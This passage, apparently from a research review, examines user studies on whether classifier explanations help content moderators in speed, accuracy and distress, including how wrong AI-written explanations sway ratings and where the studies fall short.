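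Calabrese and colleagues based their explanations on PLEAD, a dataset in which people had already tagged the relevant phrases, rather than on a classifier's output. They used human tags because the best available tagging model had an F1 of only about 53%, and its mistakes would have hidden the effect of good explanations.

The researchers added some errors to imitate a fairly accurate classifier. About 80% of the posts broke the policy and had a correct explanation. Another 10% broke it but had a wrong explanation, and the last 10% were harmless posts with an explanation of why they supposedly broke it. One harmless post, for example, repeated the claim that a group "are scum" and answered "Shut up". The correct tags marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the claim, but the false explanation left that tag out.

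| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post (standard error) | +0.02 s (0.32) | −1.34 s (0.32) |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Looked at them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Ignored them | 3 | 2 |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, so saving 1.34 seconds is a 7.4% reduction. Over eight hours of continuous reviewing, a moderator could judge about 127 more posts. Generic explanations did not change average speed, probably because experienced moderators already know the rules. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the structured explanations.

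The gain in speed is probably real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests. The statistical model allows moderators to have different baseline speeds but assumes that explanations help them all equally. The individual results cast doubt on that assumption. All three moderators who were slower with structured explanations saw them in the first round, when they were still getting used to the posts. Calabrese and colleagues varied the order between moderators, so practice is unlikely to explain the average gain.

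Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Overall accuracy is not a sensitive measure here, since a moderator who called every post a violation would score 90%, and the 25 moderators scored between 73% and 92% with no explanation. The separate results for harmless posts are more useful. Each moderator judged 80 of these posts, giving 2,000 judgements per condition, which is enough to show a change of about three percentage points if the researchers pooled them. They found no significant change on the harmless posts, or on the hateful posts with wrong explanations. This is some evidence that professional moderators don't simply accept a false explanation.

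The trial doesn't show whether highlighted words alone would save time, because its structured explanations also named the role of each highlighted phrase. HateXplain-style classifiers only highlight words. Some moderators also said they still had to read the whole post for context, which limits how much time any highlighting can save.

### Written explanations and accuracy

In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested free-text explanations that named the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies. For harmless posts, the explanation gave a reason the post was acceptable, such as swearing without prejudice. They asked 454 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to act as moderators and judge 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic.

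One group of workers saw no explanation and another saw only the name of the targeted group. A third saw explanations from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, and a fourth saw explanations that the researchers wrote themselves. All of the researchers' explanations were correct, but some of the model's were not:

| Posts | Correct GPT-3.5 explanations | Workers' accuracy with GPT-3.5 | Workers' accuracy with researchers' explanations |
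|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60.0% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90.0% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

Compared with no explanation, the researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts, 7.7 on harmless ones that looked toxic and 4.7 overall. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts. (The gap between 7.2 and 2.4 is smaller than the 7.7-point gap in the table, perhaps because the table merges four possible decisions into two.)

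It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the reasons. An explanation that describes a stereotype or says that a post contains no prejudice also reveals the answer, and no group saw only a "toxic" or "harmless" label from the same source to test whether the reasons added anything. Workers also didn't follow the explanations very closely. On subtly toxic posts, they gave the wrong answer about a third of the time even when the explanation was correct. Workers who saw GPT-3.5's explanations would have scored higher overall by always agreeing with them.

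Explanations also made these workers slower. The median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to between 14.6 and 15.0, and the increase was nearly as large for the group that saw only one or two words naming the target. That group was also the most likely to call the task mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% for either kind of full explanation).

The Snapchat moderators, by contrast, became faster. They had far more experience, and their explanations were tags inside the post instead of extra sentences to read. The trials differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

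Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, did compare written information with a bare label. They recruited 232 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Participants always saw how one demographic group of annotators had rated the conversation. In some conditions they also got help from a model:

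| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| A model's prediction alone | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Written cues from an earlier method | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Written cues from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

Guo and colleagues trained ComplLLM, a language model, to point out relevant features of a conversation that the first rating had missed. Its cues raised accuracy by 11 points, while a strong model's prediction alone did not help. Cues from an earlier method didn't help either, so putting information into words is not enough to raise accuracy.

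These cues add information to someone else's rating rather than explaining a classifier's decision, and a moderator may benefit more from learning what a classifier missed than from seeing why it chose its label. The conversations are also quite different from hateful posts, and they may have been unusually hard to judge, since participants without help did no better than chance.

### When the explanation is wrong

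In *BiasX*, GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation that wrongly described one subtly toxic post as harmless. Of the workers who read this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested this effect on purpose. They chose 100 tweets from HateXplain and asked GPT-3 to explain both why each one was hateful and why it was not. If a tweet had a right answer, at least one of its explanations therefore argued for the wrong one. The tweets were rated from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful) by 2,400 crowd workers in the United States, with different people in each round. The table shows average ratings for two ways of prompting GPT-3.

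| Explanation | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short, argues that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Short, both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, argues that it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, argues that it is not hateful | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 |

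Short explanations clearly influenced people's ratings. Calling a non-hateful tweet hateful raised its rating by 0.48, and calling a hateful tweet harmless lowered it by 0.39. Wrong step-by-step explanations had weaker effects (+0.09 and −0.15), and neither was significant.

Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. This figure probably overstates the harm. They counted a tweet as misjudged if the majority of three people who read an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who had not. Two groups of three would sometimes disagree anyway. If a third of all readers find a tweet hateful, a group of three has a

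$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.26$

chance of calling it hateful, and two such groups disagree 38% of the time (2 × 0.26 × 0.74). HateXplain's annotators had split two to one on half of the tweets. If readers in general split the same way, and agree completely on the other half, about 19% of the tweets would change label without any explanation. Repeating the first round with new people would have shown the real figure. The average ratings are better evidence that false explanations persuade people.

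This matters for classifiers such as ThinkGuard that output a label before explaining it, because their explanations would justify a wrong label much as GPT-3's did here. Wang and colleagues recommend showing arguments for both labels, which kept average ratings close to those given without explanations. But the step-by-step version averaged 173 words, for posts as short as a tweet, and 69 of the 300 people who received it didn't scroll far enough to read it all.

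Highlighted words seem to have less influence on people's decisions. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) gave people advice from an unreliable toxicity classifier, with or without highlights on the words that had influenced it. The highlights had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how often they agreed with the classifier, but they made the task feel less demanding.

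### Highlighted words and distress

*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how explanations affected people's feelings as well as their decisions. The 283 participants were crowd workers from Prolific, not moderators, and about half of them were Asian. Each person reviewed 12 tweets that a RoBERTa classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech related to COVID-19. Half of the flags were wrong according to the dataset's labels.

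One group saw only the tweet and the classifier's decision. The second also saw a LIME saliency map, which highlighted the words that had affected the decision. The third saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited tweet that the classifier no longer flagged, such as one with "chinese virus" changed to "corona virus". The researchers wrote the counterfactuals themselves because programs produced poor ones.

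Nguyen and colleagues measured discomfort by asking people before and after the task to rate six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, from 1 to 5. The total rose by 3.42 points without an explanation but only 1.70 with a saliency map (p = 0.033). They suggest that highlighting lets people look at a few words without taking in the whole insult. If that is the reason, highlighting could also make people read less carefully, which matters most for posts where the context makes a slur harmless.

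Counterfactuals raised Asian participants' discomfort by 4.11 points, compared with 1.74 for the others. But the Asian participants finished the 12 tweets faster, in 257 seconds instead of 349. A company that wanted quick decisions could therefore be tempted to give anti-Asian posts to Asian moderators, who would find the work more upsetting.

People who saw counterfactuals also agreed slightly more after the task with three statements meant to measure anti-Asian bias. Their agreement rose by an average of 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for people who saw no explanation. But one statement was that the Chinese Communist Party spies on innocent Chinese people, and agreeing with that isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice.

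Saliency maps and counterfactuals both made people slower than no explanation did. Nguyen and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between either explanation and none, but they report that saliency maps led to more accurate decisions than counterfactuals, 47.6% against 46.5% (p = 0.022). With this much variation between people, a difference of 1.1 points would give a p-value of about 0.5, so at least one of the averages is probably a misprint. Both averages are also below the 50% that a participant would get by agreeing with every flag. The reference labels may be disputable too, because the researchers picked the tweets about which the classifier was least confident.

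Several of these results could be due to chance. Comparing three conditions on five measures takes 15 tests, and comparing Asian with non-Asian participants in each condition takes another 15. One or two of the 30 would be significant even if explanations had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues found six significant results, with p-values between 0.012 and 0.045, so some of the effects are probably real, but any one of them could be due to chance.

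Park and colleagues tried to reduce moderators' distress by changing the text instead of explaining it. Their tool, HateBuffer, covers the name of the targeted group and rewrites insults in milder words. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original. Eighty people acted as moderators for a fictional news site, some with the tool and some without. Those who saw altered comments rated them as less severe, but their negative emotions and fatigue didn't differ from the control group's. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group.

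In interviews, many participants nevertheless described the tool as protective. People can evidently like a tool that has no measurable effect on their mood, so moderators' stated preference for an explanation is weak evidence that it reduces distress. The trial was also small, with about 20 people in each of four groups, so it had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Nguyen and colleagues report for saliency maps.

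### A "behavioral evaluation" without people

*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a preprint from July that has not been peer reviewed, provides no evidence about whether explanations help people. No moderator or other reviewer took part in the study, as its limitations section notes. The "behavioral evaluation framework for reliable decision support" in its subtitle tests the behavior of classifiers. It compares their error rates on posts that do or don't mention a social group, and on posts with different mixtures of languages.

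HARL, a method described in a preprint, penalizes the squared difference between a model's word scores and human rationales. The preprint reports fewer false alarms on posts that mention a group, although not for every group, and describes these comparisons as diagnostic.

The model results also warrant caution. The preprint's classification scores for HateXplain and BullySent match those that Qureshi and colleagues published for the same datasets, although the two papers describe different loss functions. The results therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The preprint also states that BullySent has no human rationales, but reports how closely highlighted words match human rationales on that dataset.

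### The comparison nobody has made

None of these trials used explanations from a classifier trained on human rationales. The explanations came from people, from prompted language models, or from methods that measure which words affected an existing classifier's output. So we don't know whether a moderator would do better with highlighted words from SRA than with LIME applied to a classifier trained only on labels.

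Explanations from a rationale-trained classifier could help or mislead moderators. The classifier highlights words that people would mark themselves, which could help a moderator find the hostile part of a post quickly. But if the highlights look plausible without reflecting how the classifier reached its decision, they could hide a mistake, such as flagging a harmless post because of the word "gay". LIME might reveal the same mistake in a classifier trained only on labels.

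A fair trial would use posts to which both classifiers give the same label, so that only the explanations differ. It would also need a group that sees only the label, and enough wrongly flagged posts to measure over-reliance. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of wrong flags that people reject takes about 900 judgements per group. That would mean ninety people per group judging ten wrongly flagged posts each, or somewhat more people because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

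The existing trials leave other gaps. Only Calabrese and colleagues tested professional moderators, and they didn't measure distress. Nguyen and colleagues measured it after 12 tweets, while moderators may read hundreds of hateful posts a week for years. None of the trials let people correct a classifier's concept scores by hand, which is the main practical advantage of a concept bottleneck. The language models that wrote explanations in the 2023 trials are out of date. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but their explanations may make the remaining mistakes more convincing.
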